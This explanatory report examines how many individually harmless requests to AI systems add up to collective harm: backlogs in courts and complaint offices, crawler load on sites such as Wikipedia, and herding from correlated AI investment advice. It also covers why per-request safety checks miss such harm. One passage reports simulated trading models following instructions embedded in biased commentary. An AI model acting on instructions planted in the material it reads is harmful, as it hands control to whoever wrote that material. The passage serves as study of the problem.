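# Detecting collective harms built from many individually harmless requests to AI systems

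## How harmless requests add up to harm

Aggregate harm comes from the sum or correlation of many requests to AI systems, none of which anyone would refuse or call harmful by itself. The requests go to a provider, a company that runs an AI model and responds to users. A user may reasonably ask for a letter of complaint, an opinion on a share or a review of a kettle. But when many users do so, the letters reach the same office, the opinions affect the same market and the reviews appear on the same page, and their combined effect can damage the office, the market or the page. Each of these is usually called a shared resource, or a commons, because many people use it and can degrade it.

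The problem is much older than AI. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea of an accumulative harm, which many people's actions cause together though no single person's action is enough to cause it. For example, exhaust from a city's cars can make the air unhealthy even though no single car emits enough to hurt anybody. American environmental rules once applied a version of this idea. Under a 1978 definition, still present in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a cumulative impact could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions", whoever undertook them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) records the repeal of that definition.

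Smuha (2021) extends the comparison with pollution to AI in *Beyond the individual*. She distinguishes individual harm, which falls on an identifiable person, from collective harm, the sum of such harms within a group, and societal harm, which damages an interest everyone shares, such as having courts that work. She observes that societal harm usually comes from a widespread or repeated practice rather than a single occurrence. Her categories classify harms by who bears them, whereas aggregate harm is defined by how it arises and can fall on one person, a group or everybody.

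### Why a check on single requests comes up empty

Most safety checks on AI systems look at one request or one account. A classifier, or sometimes a person, reads the text and judges whether it could do harm. For example, suppose an office can decide 1,000 parking fine appeals a week. With AI assistants, people can write an appeal in five minutes, and 1,400 arrive in a week, which is 400 more than the office can handle. Each appeal is polite, truthful and legal, and would cause no trouble on its own, so the check correctly passes all 1,400.

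Looking at cause instead of content does no better. The natural question is "would this have happened without this request?", and the answer is yes every time. Suppose that the office works normally up to its capacity C and breaks down above it, and write H(N) for the harm when N appeals arrive. The contribution of any one appeal is the harm with it minus the harm without it:

H(N) − H(N − 1)

This is zero unless N is exactly C + 1. If the office receives 1,400 appeals and can handle only 1,000, every contribution is zero and so is their sum, even though the office has broken down.

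Real offices slow down more often than they break. With 400 appeals left over each week, 4,000 are waiting after ten weeks, and a newcomer waits four weeks. A single appeal now does have an effect, because everyone who joins the queue behind it waits about 2.4 minutes longer (a thousandth of a working week). Nobody notices 2.4 minutes in four weeks, but over the next 4,000 people it adds up to 160 hours. Derek Parfit's thought experiment Drops of Water, which Nefsky discusses at length in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, has the same structure. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will share the water evenly among ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man a single drop, so each person can say "it won't make a difference" and seem to be right, even though together they decide whether the men go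 on suffering.

Nefsky sorts the possible replies into two kinds. The first is to insist that a single act does, or at least might, make a difference. This is somewhat plausible in the parking office case, since some appeal was the 1,001st. Before the week begins, the expected harm from one appeal is the damage of a breakdown multiplied by the chance that the other appeals number exactly 1,000. That chance depends on the other appeals and can't be worked out from the letter, so even someone who accepts this reply needs to know the total. The second is to find a reason to act that does not depend on making a difference, such as fairness to others. Nefsky doubts that the versions she examines can work.

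That dispute is about each user's obligations. A provider, however, sets one policy for all the appeals its model drafts, so its choice can change the total in a way that one user's letter cannot. In *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, Thomas and Bartolo (2022) recommend that users ask what the world would be like if everyone used a technology exactly as they do, a question they borrow from the writer L.M. Sacasas. It is a good question, but a single user cannot answer it, while a provider can at least count the appeals its model drafts.

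In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention and applied them to ten incidents. In two of these, one involving psychological harm and the other faked images of real people, they could not determine from any single interaction whether the harm would have occurred "but for the AI". Both cases met the criteria once the researchers could assess the interactions as a group.

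Großmann (2026) makes the point more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that alignment, which roughly means that an AI system behaves as people intend, does not compose. Even if each system is shown to be aligned, it remains an open question what happens when many systems interact with one another and with institutions. The experiments behind this claim do not fully support it, since, as Großmann concedes, none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The parking office example does not depend on such experiments, because the office would have the same trouble even if every assistant were flawless.

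### Volume, correlation and dilution

The parking office is an example of harm by volume, in which requests exceed capacity. Großmann explains that AI makes this more likely because many institutions rely on friction. Anyone could always submit hundreds of comments or applications, but few people did because it took time, money or labour. One exception is the "vexatious litigant", who has a right to file each meritless claim but files so many that together they overwhelm the court. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) note that the effort and expense of filing have so far kept such people rare enough for courts to handle ad hoc. They use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI agents cause and that strains a service. They also stress that higher demand is not in itself harmful. Some of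 the 1,400 drivers had good grounds for appeal and would otherwise have paid a fine they did not owe. A rise in requests is therefore little evidence of harm unless it is compared with what the office can handle.

With correlation, the number of requests can be perfectly ordinary. Ten thousand drivers leave a city every evening, and on average one in ten takes a certain side street, which has room for 1,200 cars. If the drivers choose independently, the number on the street varies around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30, and it practically never jams. Now let them all consult similar assistants about the quickest way home, so that the choices of any two drivers have a correlation of 0.01, far too weak to notice in any pair. For n drivers who each take the street with probability p, and whose choices have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

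n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

The standard deviation rises from 30 to about 300 cars, and the street now jams on roughly one evening in four. The average is still 1,000 cars, so anyone who watched only the average would miss the change.

When many actors make the same choice at the same time like this, it is usually called herding. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), gives a reason to expect herding from language models. It says they give broadly similar answers to everyone, whereas a recommender system fits its output to each person. That oversimplifies assistants that remember their users, but their answers could be largely personalized and still have a correlation of 0.01.

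Dilution happens when low-value material crowds out the rest. Suppose a kettle has 100 reviews on a shopping site, and 20 of them contain something useful, such as a warning that the handle gets hot. A shopper who reads ten reviews will find two useful ones on average. Then buyers with nothing particular to report start asking an assistant to turn "works fine" into a polished paragraph, and 900 of these reviews appear. The 20 useful reviews are still there, but a shopper who reads ten now has less than a one in five chance of seeing any of them. The buyers did not coordinate, but together their reviews use up the shopper's limited attention, and after enough wasted reading the shopper may stop trusting reviews. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a 2026 position paper, raises a similar concern about politics, where widespread use of AI could flatten public debate into artificial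 agreement.

How to detect a collective harm depends on how the total becomes harmful. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) studies outcomes that are worse than the sum of the wrongful harm in the separate acts. In threshold cases, harm begins when some quantity passes a certain level. In "insignificant difference" cases, no single step matters and harm has no precise starting point, though Kahn notes that it is controversial whether such cases exist. Compound cases need several different factors at once, as when a shared route suggestion meets roadworks. An office with a fixed capacity is close to a threshold case, and an analyst can find the threshold and set an alarm below it. The review page looks more like an insignificant-difference case. It got steadily worse between 100 and 1,000 reviews, so someone has to choose where to set the alarm without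 a natural threshold to guide them.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The central case is independent users acting in good faith. Kahn's test is that the contributors have neither a shared way of making decisions nor an intention to act together. The people appealing their parking fines have never heard of one another. None of them is to blame, and suspending any of their accounts would be unfair and useless.

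In other cases, each act is already slightly wrong and the small wrongs accumulate. Gomez and colleagues cite the images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok without those people's consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak. They rate a single image at perhaps 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale and the whole pattern at 4 or 5, although no single category of harm reached 4 when they applied the scale's quantified descriptions. A stricter check on single requests would have helped because every image was objectionable, but the same check would find nothing wrong with parking appeals. Kahn distinguishes such cases for a similar reason. When people hunt a species to extinction for pleasure, one can simply demand that each hunter stop.

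Coordinated abuse is the use of several accounts under common direction to do what one account would not be allowed to do.

Finally, harm can build up gradually in a single user. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) defines "accumulative AI risk" as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of a person's exchanges with AI. In its example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant keeps validating one version of events, and the alternatives become harder to consider. Li and colleagues argue that safety work underestimates such harms because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents, which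 they call trajectory neglect. These harms have no striking moment that draws attention. Their cause is hard to establish, since a user who grows isolated may be turning to the assistant because of the isolation. Measuring them requires deciding in advance which outcome to follow, for how long and against what baseline.

Li and colleagues note that repeated use is not harmful in itself. It can strengthen learning or give real support, and they cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness for a while. They also cite a four-week randomised study of chatbot use that found no significant effects of the conditions it assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the experimenters had not randomised the amount of use, so the result cannot show which came first. The argument supports longer studies of individual users, which need different data. Counts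 across accounts can reveal a surge of parking appeals that no single user's history would show, but detecting one user's drift requires that user's history. If many users drifted in the same way, the result would be what Gomez and colleagues call a standing condition, a continuing low-level harm across a population with no event that starts it.

### Who can see what

A provider sees the requests people make but rarely what happens afterward. It can tell that several hundred people wanted help with a parking appeal last week, but not how many sent the letter, whether the office was short of staff, or how long anyone waited. Schmitz and colleagues cite a classification in which about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini sought help in dealing with government, but such a figure can't show whether any particular office is struggling. Gomez and colleagues describe the same gap for serious single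 events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The developer may observe the event while the damage happens outside its systems, and nobody sees both. With aggregate harm, the provider doesn't even have an event to observe. A provider with competitors sees even less, because it sees only the requests made to its own systems. If three providers share the 1,400 appeals equally, each sees about 470, which the office could handle easily.

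The affected institution has the opposite problem. It sees the backlog, the late replies and the longer letters, but the letters are not labelled with the software that helped write them. Appeals can also rise for other reasons, such as higher fines or more wardens. Schmitz and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched 12 countries for services under strain from AI use. They found 2,288 candidates, but fewer than one in twenty met their criteria. The biggest obstacle was the requirement that an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the surge to AI. The low yield may therefore reflect the difficulty offices have in proving the cause as much as a scarcity of cases.

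Complaints from the people harmed will not fill this gap in detection, for three reasons Smuha gives. People often do not know that an AI system played a part, or cannot show that it did. The loss to each person is often too small to be worth a challenge. And so many parties contribute to the harm that identifying its cause may be practically impossible. Someone who has waited four weeks for a decision on a parking fine faces all three obstacles.

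Neither AI providers nor the affected institutions can see the whole pattern, so detection has to start where the damage appears, by measuring strain on public services and websites, correlated advice in markets, and pollution of shared information. Providers then need a way to summarise what users ask for across an entire service. Both providers and institutions need a baseline, the normal level and variation of whatever they count, before they can decide when a rise should set off an alarm. After an alarm, someone has to find out whether the users behind it are independent or under common direction, a problem fraud investigators have long worked on. This is cross-user monitoring, which combines data from many accounts, and it needs privacy limits before providers and institutions start pooling their evidence. The last step is to choose a response, and research on shared resources, especially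 Elinor Ostrom's, is the obvious place to look for rules.

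## Measuring strain on public services and websites

An office that can decide 1,000 parking appeals a week falls behind when 1,400 arrive. It struggles even at 990, because waiting times climb steeply as arrivals approach capacity.

Take an office that handles cases one at a time and can finish 100 a day on average. Cases arrive irregularly, and some take longer than others. In some hours several arrive together and a queue forms, while in others the staff have nothing to do, and they can't use the idle time to decide cases that have not arrived yet. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in days, is

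1 / (C − A)

where C is the number of cases the office can handle in a day and A is the number that arrive. With 80 arrivals a day, a case takes 0.05 days. With 95 it takes 0.2 days, and with 99 a whole day. The first 15 extra cases make the wait four times as long, and the next four make it five times as long again. At 100 or more there is no stable average, and the backlog grows for as long as arrivals stay that high.

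The same 5% rise in requests can be trivial or serious, depending on how close an office is to capacity. An office that can finish 100 cases a day will hardly notice a rise from 80 to 84 a day, but a rise from 95 to 99.75 will increase its average time from 0.2 days to four. Longer cases have much the same effect as more cases. If the number stays at 95 a day but each case takes 5% more work, the office can finish only about 95.2 a day, and the average time rises to 4.2 days.

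Real offices have several caseworkers, who may work late or deal with easy cases first, and many start with a months-long backlog. But waiting times still rise steeply near capacity in almost any queue with irregular arrivals, so measuring strain requires three numbers: how many requests arrive, how much work each one takes, and how much spare capacity there is.

### How widespread the strain is

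In a study of agentic flooding published in August 2026, Schmitz and colleagues looked for services under this kind of strain. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 candidates. Further model calls researched and criticised each case for up to five rounds, and a person checked every case in the final dataset.

A case had to meet three criteria. First, AI had to plausibly make the requests easier to produce, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online. Second, there had to be evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted this mechanism, and a rise in volume alone was not enough. Third, the government body itself or a reputable outside source had to attribute the change to AI. In total, 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions qualified. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

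Requests had become more numerous in 60% of the cases, longer or more complex in 90%, and both in half. In 87%, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text with little effort, then submitted it by hand. The researchers saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Some letters to a German social court were more than 4,000 pages long. Most people seemed to be acting in good faith, though some in Brazil had used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits.

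Given the 90% figure, an office that only counts requests will probably miss much of the change. *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, from the consumer organisation Which?, reports that up to a third of a sample of complaints to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service seemed to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted, and that some took caseworkers a long time to verify. Staff can't simply throw such letters away. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, advises in *freedom of information foi and artificial intelligence* that a request can be valid even if it cites case law that does not exist.

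The dataset may also overrepresent complexity, because officials recognise AI by reading what it writes. If an agent fills in a short form with tick boxes, the form looks like anyone else's. A surge of such forms would show up only in the number of requests, and officials would have less reason to attribute it to AI.

### Why the dataset cannot show that AI is the cause

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases, all from services where somebody had already blamed AI for a surge. The dataset has no comparison group of surges that nobody blamed on AI, or of similar services that had no surge, so it can't show what share of services are affected or how much of any rise is due to AI. Only 25 of the cases have volume figures over time, and some of the rises began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

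The researchers admit all this, but they add that any other explanation would need many officials, in different countries and services, to have made the same mistake independently. This is only partly reassuring, because officials read the same news and go to the same conferences, so if one of them wrongly blames AI, others may well follow.

The dataset probably also misses real cases, since few offices have looked into AI's role. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* used freedom of information requests to obtain monthly case numbers from a dozen British complaints bodies. The numbers were broadly rising, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed whether AI contributed. In Germany, Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label AI-written filings, so the court's estimates are based on its judges' experience and vary by area of law. The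 German government told the Bundestag that it had no concrete findings on a rise in AI-written filings in other German courts.

American federal courts offer better evidence, because they record every civil case and whether each side had a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for many years, but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was concentrated in cases that depend mostly on writing a clear account of events, such as consumer credit disputes, and was absent from patent and securities cases. In all but six states, the number of self-represented cases was higher than in any year before AI. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to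 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have identified a causal effect, though they find the figures hard to explain without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is much more sceptical. It points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers, which would also explain why the rise is in consumer cases and not in patents. The largest yearly jump came in 2025, when federal agencies were withdrawing from cases they had brought on the public's behalf. And the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for their detector did not include legal text. This last objection has limited force, because the detector flagged only one complaint in 800 before 2023, so it evidently did not mistake ordinary legal prose for AI writing.

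One way to test these explanations is to find a group that used the same courts but had less access to AI. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as this comparison group. In each of 89 court districts, they subtracted the change in self-representation among prisoners from the change among other litigants. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new local rule. By 2025 the gap between the two groups had widened by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after adjusting for the existing trend.

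This largely answers the point about 2021, but not the one about debt. Credit card debt affects people outside prison far more than prisoners, so its effect would not cancel out. Most prisoners also already file without lawyers, so their self-represented share has little room to rise. However, Georgetown Law's precedent for a rise caused by hardship is in doubt. Georgetown Law reports that the self-represented share rose from 10% in 2008 to 14% in 2012, but Zhang and colleagues find that it stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. AI has probably contributed to the recent rise, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the economy.

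### More work without longer waits

The same court records show that waiting times can miss added strain. Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases were resolved within 180 days as before the pandemic. But the average number of entries in the court's record of a case's first 180 days (each motion, response or order is an entry) had grown from 16.9 to 23.3. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court were up 158% by the second quarter of 2025.

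Some entries take more work than others, as a contested motion takes more time than a routine notice. Still, somebody has to deal with the extra filings, and judges may be making time for them by spending less on other things. Waiting times would then rise only once judges could cut back no further.

Case quality also matters, because weak cases may be quicker to dispose of. Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes, with judges dismissing about 60% of resolved self-represented cases before AI and 63% afterwards. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million filings and looked more closely at civil rights and certain other statutory claims. Among those claims, complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to be dismissed and ended at earlier stages. The two findings are compatible because the flagged complaints are only part of the total.

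British figures are more direct evidence of strain, though they are less informative about its cause. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that in a year, claims against employers rose by 39% and the backlog of individual claims rose by 55%, to 64,000. Judges blamed AI for making submissions more numerous and complex.

Judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is more demanding than an ordinary complaint. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,630 applications in England and Wales in the first half of 2026. If the second half is the same, the year's total will be 5,260, 44% more than the 3,647 in 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI. Applicants need a judge's permission to proceed, so Guy and Tomlinson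 suggest checking whether judges are refusing it more often, as they would expect if AI is producing weaker claims. They also warn that the rise looks less dramatic beside the caseloads of the mid-2010s.

The choice of starting point can mislead in the same way. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, notes that County Court claims rose by 30% between the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the last quarter of 2025. But JUSTICE also calls the 2022 figure a relative low, so some of the increase may just be a return to normal.

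### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues also list five factors that may predict how likely AI is to flood a service and eight that may predict how bad the result would be. They combine these factors in a risk matrix, a grid that officials could use to compare services. They suspect that the services most at risk are those that offer people money but have so far relied on difficult paperwork to keep demand down, such as courts and tax offices.

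They based the factors mainly on theory and earlier surges in demand. They have not tested whether the matrix predicts anything or placed their 84 cases in it. Germany's social courts, which decide disputes over welfare benefits and social insurance, would be a good place to test it.

| Factors | What raises the risk | German social courts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: AI capability and public access to it | Useful tools that are cheap to use | High: a free chatbot can draft an application |
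| 3: Design of the service | An interface that AI can work with | High: the courts accept long free text |
| 4: Effort of applying | Difficulty that used to put people off | High: legal argument is hard for a layperson |
| 5: Expected benefit | More to gain from applying | High: a household's income may depend on the result |
| 6–9: Efficiency and flexibility | Little ability to absorb a surge | Mixed: one court has become faster |
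| 10–11: Legal constraints | Fixed entitlements and a duty to process each request | High: a judge must deal with every application |
| 12–13: Slack in budgets and rules | Budgets that assume few people claim, and costly successes | Uncertain: each success may cost money, but success may not be more common |

Schmitz and colleagues cite reports that the caseload of some social courts grew by 55% in 2025, largely because of AI. They found that people challenged decisions with money at stake more often, but saw no evidence that their chances of winning had improved.

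Severity is harder to judge. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) links a sharp rise in urgent applications largely to AI, especially in the second half of the year. Yet the court's backlog grew by only 4.4%, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. Duisburg may have had more spare capacity than the matrix suggests. The mix of cases may also explain the result. Urgent applications are usually decided quickly, so if the average includes them, a large number could lower it even while ordinary cases slow down. The court would have to publish separate figures for urgent and ordinary cases to show which explanation is right.

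In August 2026 the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned in taz, a Berlin newspaper, that the courts could become blocked. In November the justice ministers of the German states were already calling for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a fee.

### Websites: what a page request costs

Websites have queues too, but some requests take more work to serve than others, and the person making a request can't see the difference. Large sites keep copies of popular pages in caches, which are stores placed close to readers. A reader who opens a popular article gets a copy from a nearby cache, which takes very little computing or bandwidth. If nobody has asked for a page recently, the request has to travel to the site's main data centre, which takes more of both.

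Human readers mostly want the same few pages at the same time, while a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, tends to work through all of a site's pages, including many that hardly anyone reads. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025), which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Taken at face value, these figures mean that each page view by a bot generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as one by a person.

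The bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia grew by 50% after January 2024, mostly because automated programs were collecting images. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of one of his presidential debates, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. Some of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The site could normally have handled such a surge, but bots were already using part of its spare capacity.

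A single faulty crawler can harm a smaller site. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, described one in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024). The crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files in a month, nearly 10 of them in one day, at a cost of more than $5,000. It had no working check against fetching the same files repeatedly.

### Crawling and fetching for a user

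The harm in these cases comes from individual crawler operators, not from many users' requests adding up. A company that crawls the web for training data does so without any user's request, and it alone decides how many pages to take and how quickly. If the crawler identifies itself, an unhappy site owner knows whom to complain to. The crawler at Read the Docs had a fault that its operator could fix.

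Opening pages to answer a user's question is different. Suppose a person shopping for a kettle would have looked at three pages of a small shop's website, but an assistant looks at 20 before it answers. If 1,000 people ask in one afternoon, the shop gets 20,000 page requests instead of 3,000, and its site may slow down. Crawling to build a search index falls between the two, because it serves users' questions but happens before anyone has asked them.

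Site owners can partly separate these kinds of traffic by the names that programs give when they request a page. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages in response to users' questions. *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, sorted AI crawling this way and found that over 12 months about 80% was for training, 18% for search and 2% for users' requests. Crawling for users' requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to Cloudflare's review of that year. Figures for AI crawling in 2025 therefore mostly reflect the decisions of a few companies rather than requests from users, but they are a poor guide to the proportions a year later.

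The names are also easy to leave out or fake. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation described a surge in human-looking traffic in spring 2025, mostly from Brazil. After improving its detection, the foundation concluded that much of this traffic came from bots built to avoid notice. Human page views had appeared to rise, but the corrected figures were about 8% lower than a year earlier. A site that can't distinguish readers from bots can still measure its total load, but it can't determine who is responsible for it.

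### What a provider could count

An AI provider can fill part of this gap from its own records. The most basic indicator is the number of requests per destination, such as appeals drafted to a particular parking office each week. This count can be nearly exact for websites, because the provider's servers usually fetch the pages and can log each one. It is less accurate for letters, because users may not name the office, may ask for several drafts of one letter, or may never send it.

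Even a perfect count of letters would overstate the increase in demand. Zhang and colleagues model someone with a legal problem who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or give up. Cheaper drafting adds new cases from people who would otherwise have given up. It also leads some people to go to court alone instead of hiring a lawyer, but their cases would have reached the court anyway. Both groups send the provider the same request, so it can't count only the new cases.

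The second indicator is length. Suppose a provider drafts 50 appeals a week to an office, and the typical appeal grows from two pages to six. The office still receives 50 appeals, but it now has 300 pages to read instead of 100. Tracking the longest submissions as well as the typical one is useful because a single 4,000-page letter would hardly move the median. Length is only a rough guide to work, since staff can skim padding but may need an hour to check one invented court ruling in a short letter.

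The third indicator compares these numbers with what the service can handle. Some courts publish how many cases they close each year, and if a court has a constant backlog, that is a fair estimate of its capacity. Dividing the provider's drafts by this figure gives its share of capacity. The share is easy to misread, though, because what matters in a queue is the capacity that remains. If additional requests take up a fraction f of the spare capacity, the simple queue's average time is multiplied by

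1 / (1 − f)

Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day and receives 80. Ten more a day use 10% of its total capacity but half of its spare capacity, so the average time doubles. If the office already receives 89, the same ten use ten-elevenths of its spare capacity, and the average time becomes 11 times as long. To calculate f, a provider needs to know how many requests reach the office from everyone else, including users of competing providers and people who write their own letters, and only the office has that number.

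## Measuring correlated AI advice in markets

An ordinary number of AI requests can harm a market if the answers are too similar, whereas a parking office is harmed when too many people write to it.

Suppose a million people each hold shares in the same company, and an assistant gives each of them good advice: sell $500 worth, because too much of their savings is in one place. If they ask at different times over a year of 250 trading days, they sell $2 million worth a day, which nobody notices because investors normally trade $200 million worth daily. But if they all ask on the same afternoon after a worrying headline, they try to sell $500 million worth at once, and the price drops long before the last of them has sold. The advice depended on being able to sell at about the current price, which any one of them could do, but not all of them at once. The fall also hurts people who never consulted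 an assistant, such as a retired couple who had to sell that week.

In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions (cited in Kohli 2026, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*).

### Counting independent decision-makers

In the side-street example, a correlation too weak to notice between any two drivers made the total far more variable. The same arithmetic gives a simple measure for advice. Suppose N users each decide how much of a share to buy or sell, each decision has variance σ², and any two decisions have correlation r. The variance of their average decision is

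σ² [1 + (N − 1) r] / N

If M people decided independently, the variance of their average would be σ² / M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent decision-makers:

M = N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

A million users whose decisions have a correlation of 0.5 count as about two independent users, and at a correlation of 0.01 they count as about 100. Adding more users hardly raises this number, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

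Markets depend on mistakes cancelling out. When a million people decide independently, sales made for bad reasons mostly offset purchases made for bad reasons, and the price barely moves. If their decisions are so correlated that they amount to only two independent ones, their mistakes mostly push the price the same way.

A small effective number isn't always bad. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, a million users who all buy it will push the price towards $120. The harm comes from the part of each decision that the share's value does not justify, so an analyst needs to measure how correlated that part is across users.

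### How alike the models are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tried to measure how much models' trading decisions correlate for reasons other than the gap between a share's price and its value. They gave seven language models 64 versions of a trading decision, varying that gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how strongly it responded to the gap, subtracted that response, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. Averaging over more and more models removed only about half of the leftover variance. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so even a large number of such models is equivalent to about two independent ones.

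Pairs of more capable models were more correlated. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference, which suggests that an investor who checks one leading model's advice against a rival company's model is not getting an independent second opinion. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, and a sample this small could easily miss a real effect of sharing a company.

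Live advice looks even more uniform. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. A majority vote among them was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for three independent voters of the same accuracy.

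The 0.96 overstates how alike the models are. It excludes days on which any model's call was "hold", and when all three calls are "buy", the models are always right or wrong together. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", compared with fewer than 2% of Claude's. Zhang also cites research on actual trading, which found that orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after the launch of ChatGPT. This is consistent with investors having begun to consult the same few models, but doesn't prove that they had.

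Ross and colleagues tested how similar language models affect prices by putting them in a simulated market for a single share, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. As language models replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only language models, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those of the random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always traded in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but did so only 42% of the time when it was biased.

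The paper's title goes beyond what this experiment showed. Each simulated market contained only one family of models. The researchers infer that markets of more capable models do worse from the simulation and the earlier finding that capable models are more alike, but they did not show it directly. The commentary also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, which are rare in real news, so part of the effect may come from models following instructions they should have ignored.

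### What drives a market-wide sell-off

Kohli simulated a larger market, in which AI assistants manage clients' savings across 20 big American companies and cash. Each assistant forms a view of the companies, decides how much of each stock the client should hold, applies an automatic safety rule, and trades. Their combined orders move prices less than proportionally, so four times as much selling moves a price about twice as far. All other price movements come from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022, which Kohli resampled in blocks averaging 20 days so that bad days still cluster.

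The correlation between two clients' advice has three ingredients. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in advice reflects the client's own circumstances, which no two clients share. Of the remaining 60%, a fraction of 0.48 is common to all models, and the rest is common only to clients of the same provider. Going by chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market, two random clients share a provider with probability 0.66. The correlation is therefore

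r = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

and 1/r gives an effective number of about 2.0, however many clients there are.

The 40% figure is not based on a measurement, and Kohli varies it between 20% and 90% elsewhere in the work. The middle row of the table below shows Kohli's results for three mixes of providers. The other two rows apply the same formula with 20% and 90%.

| Variation due to the client's circumstances | Consumer chatbot market | Business market for AI models | Endless equal providers |
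|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 12 | 16 | 21 |

Clients' personal circumstances affect how correlated AI investment advice is far more than the number of providers does. A provider could estimate their effect by asking its model the same investment question for many invented clients and measuring how much the answers vary.

In Kohli's simulation, a market with two effective investors crashed no more often than one with ten. Kohli measured how far the assistants' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When assistants managed 1% of the market, the fall was at least 0.6%, and when they managed 15%, it was at least 2.2%. The result hardly changed whether every assistant had independent views or all of them used a single provider.

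An opinion about one company mostly moves money between companies. An assistant that rates one share poorly sells it and buys another, so a million identical opinions can sharply lower the price of a single share while leaving the market as a whole where it was. The whole market falls only if clients reduce their total holdings at the same time, which automatic rules make them do in the simulation. Half of the assistants cut a client's holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them once the client has lost 15%. Clients also consult their assistants more often after a big price move.

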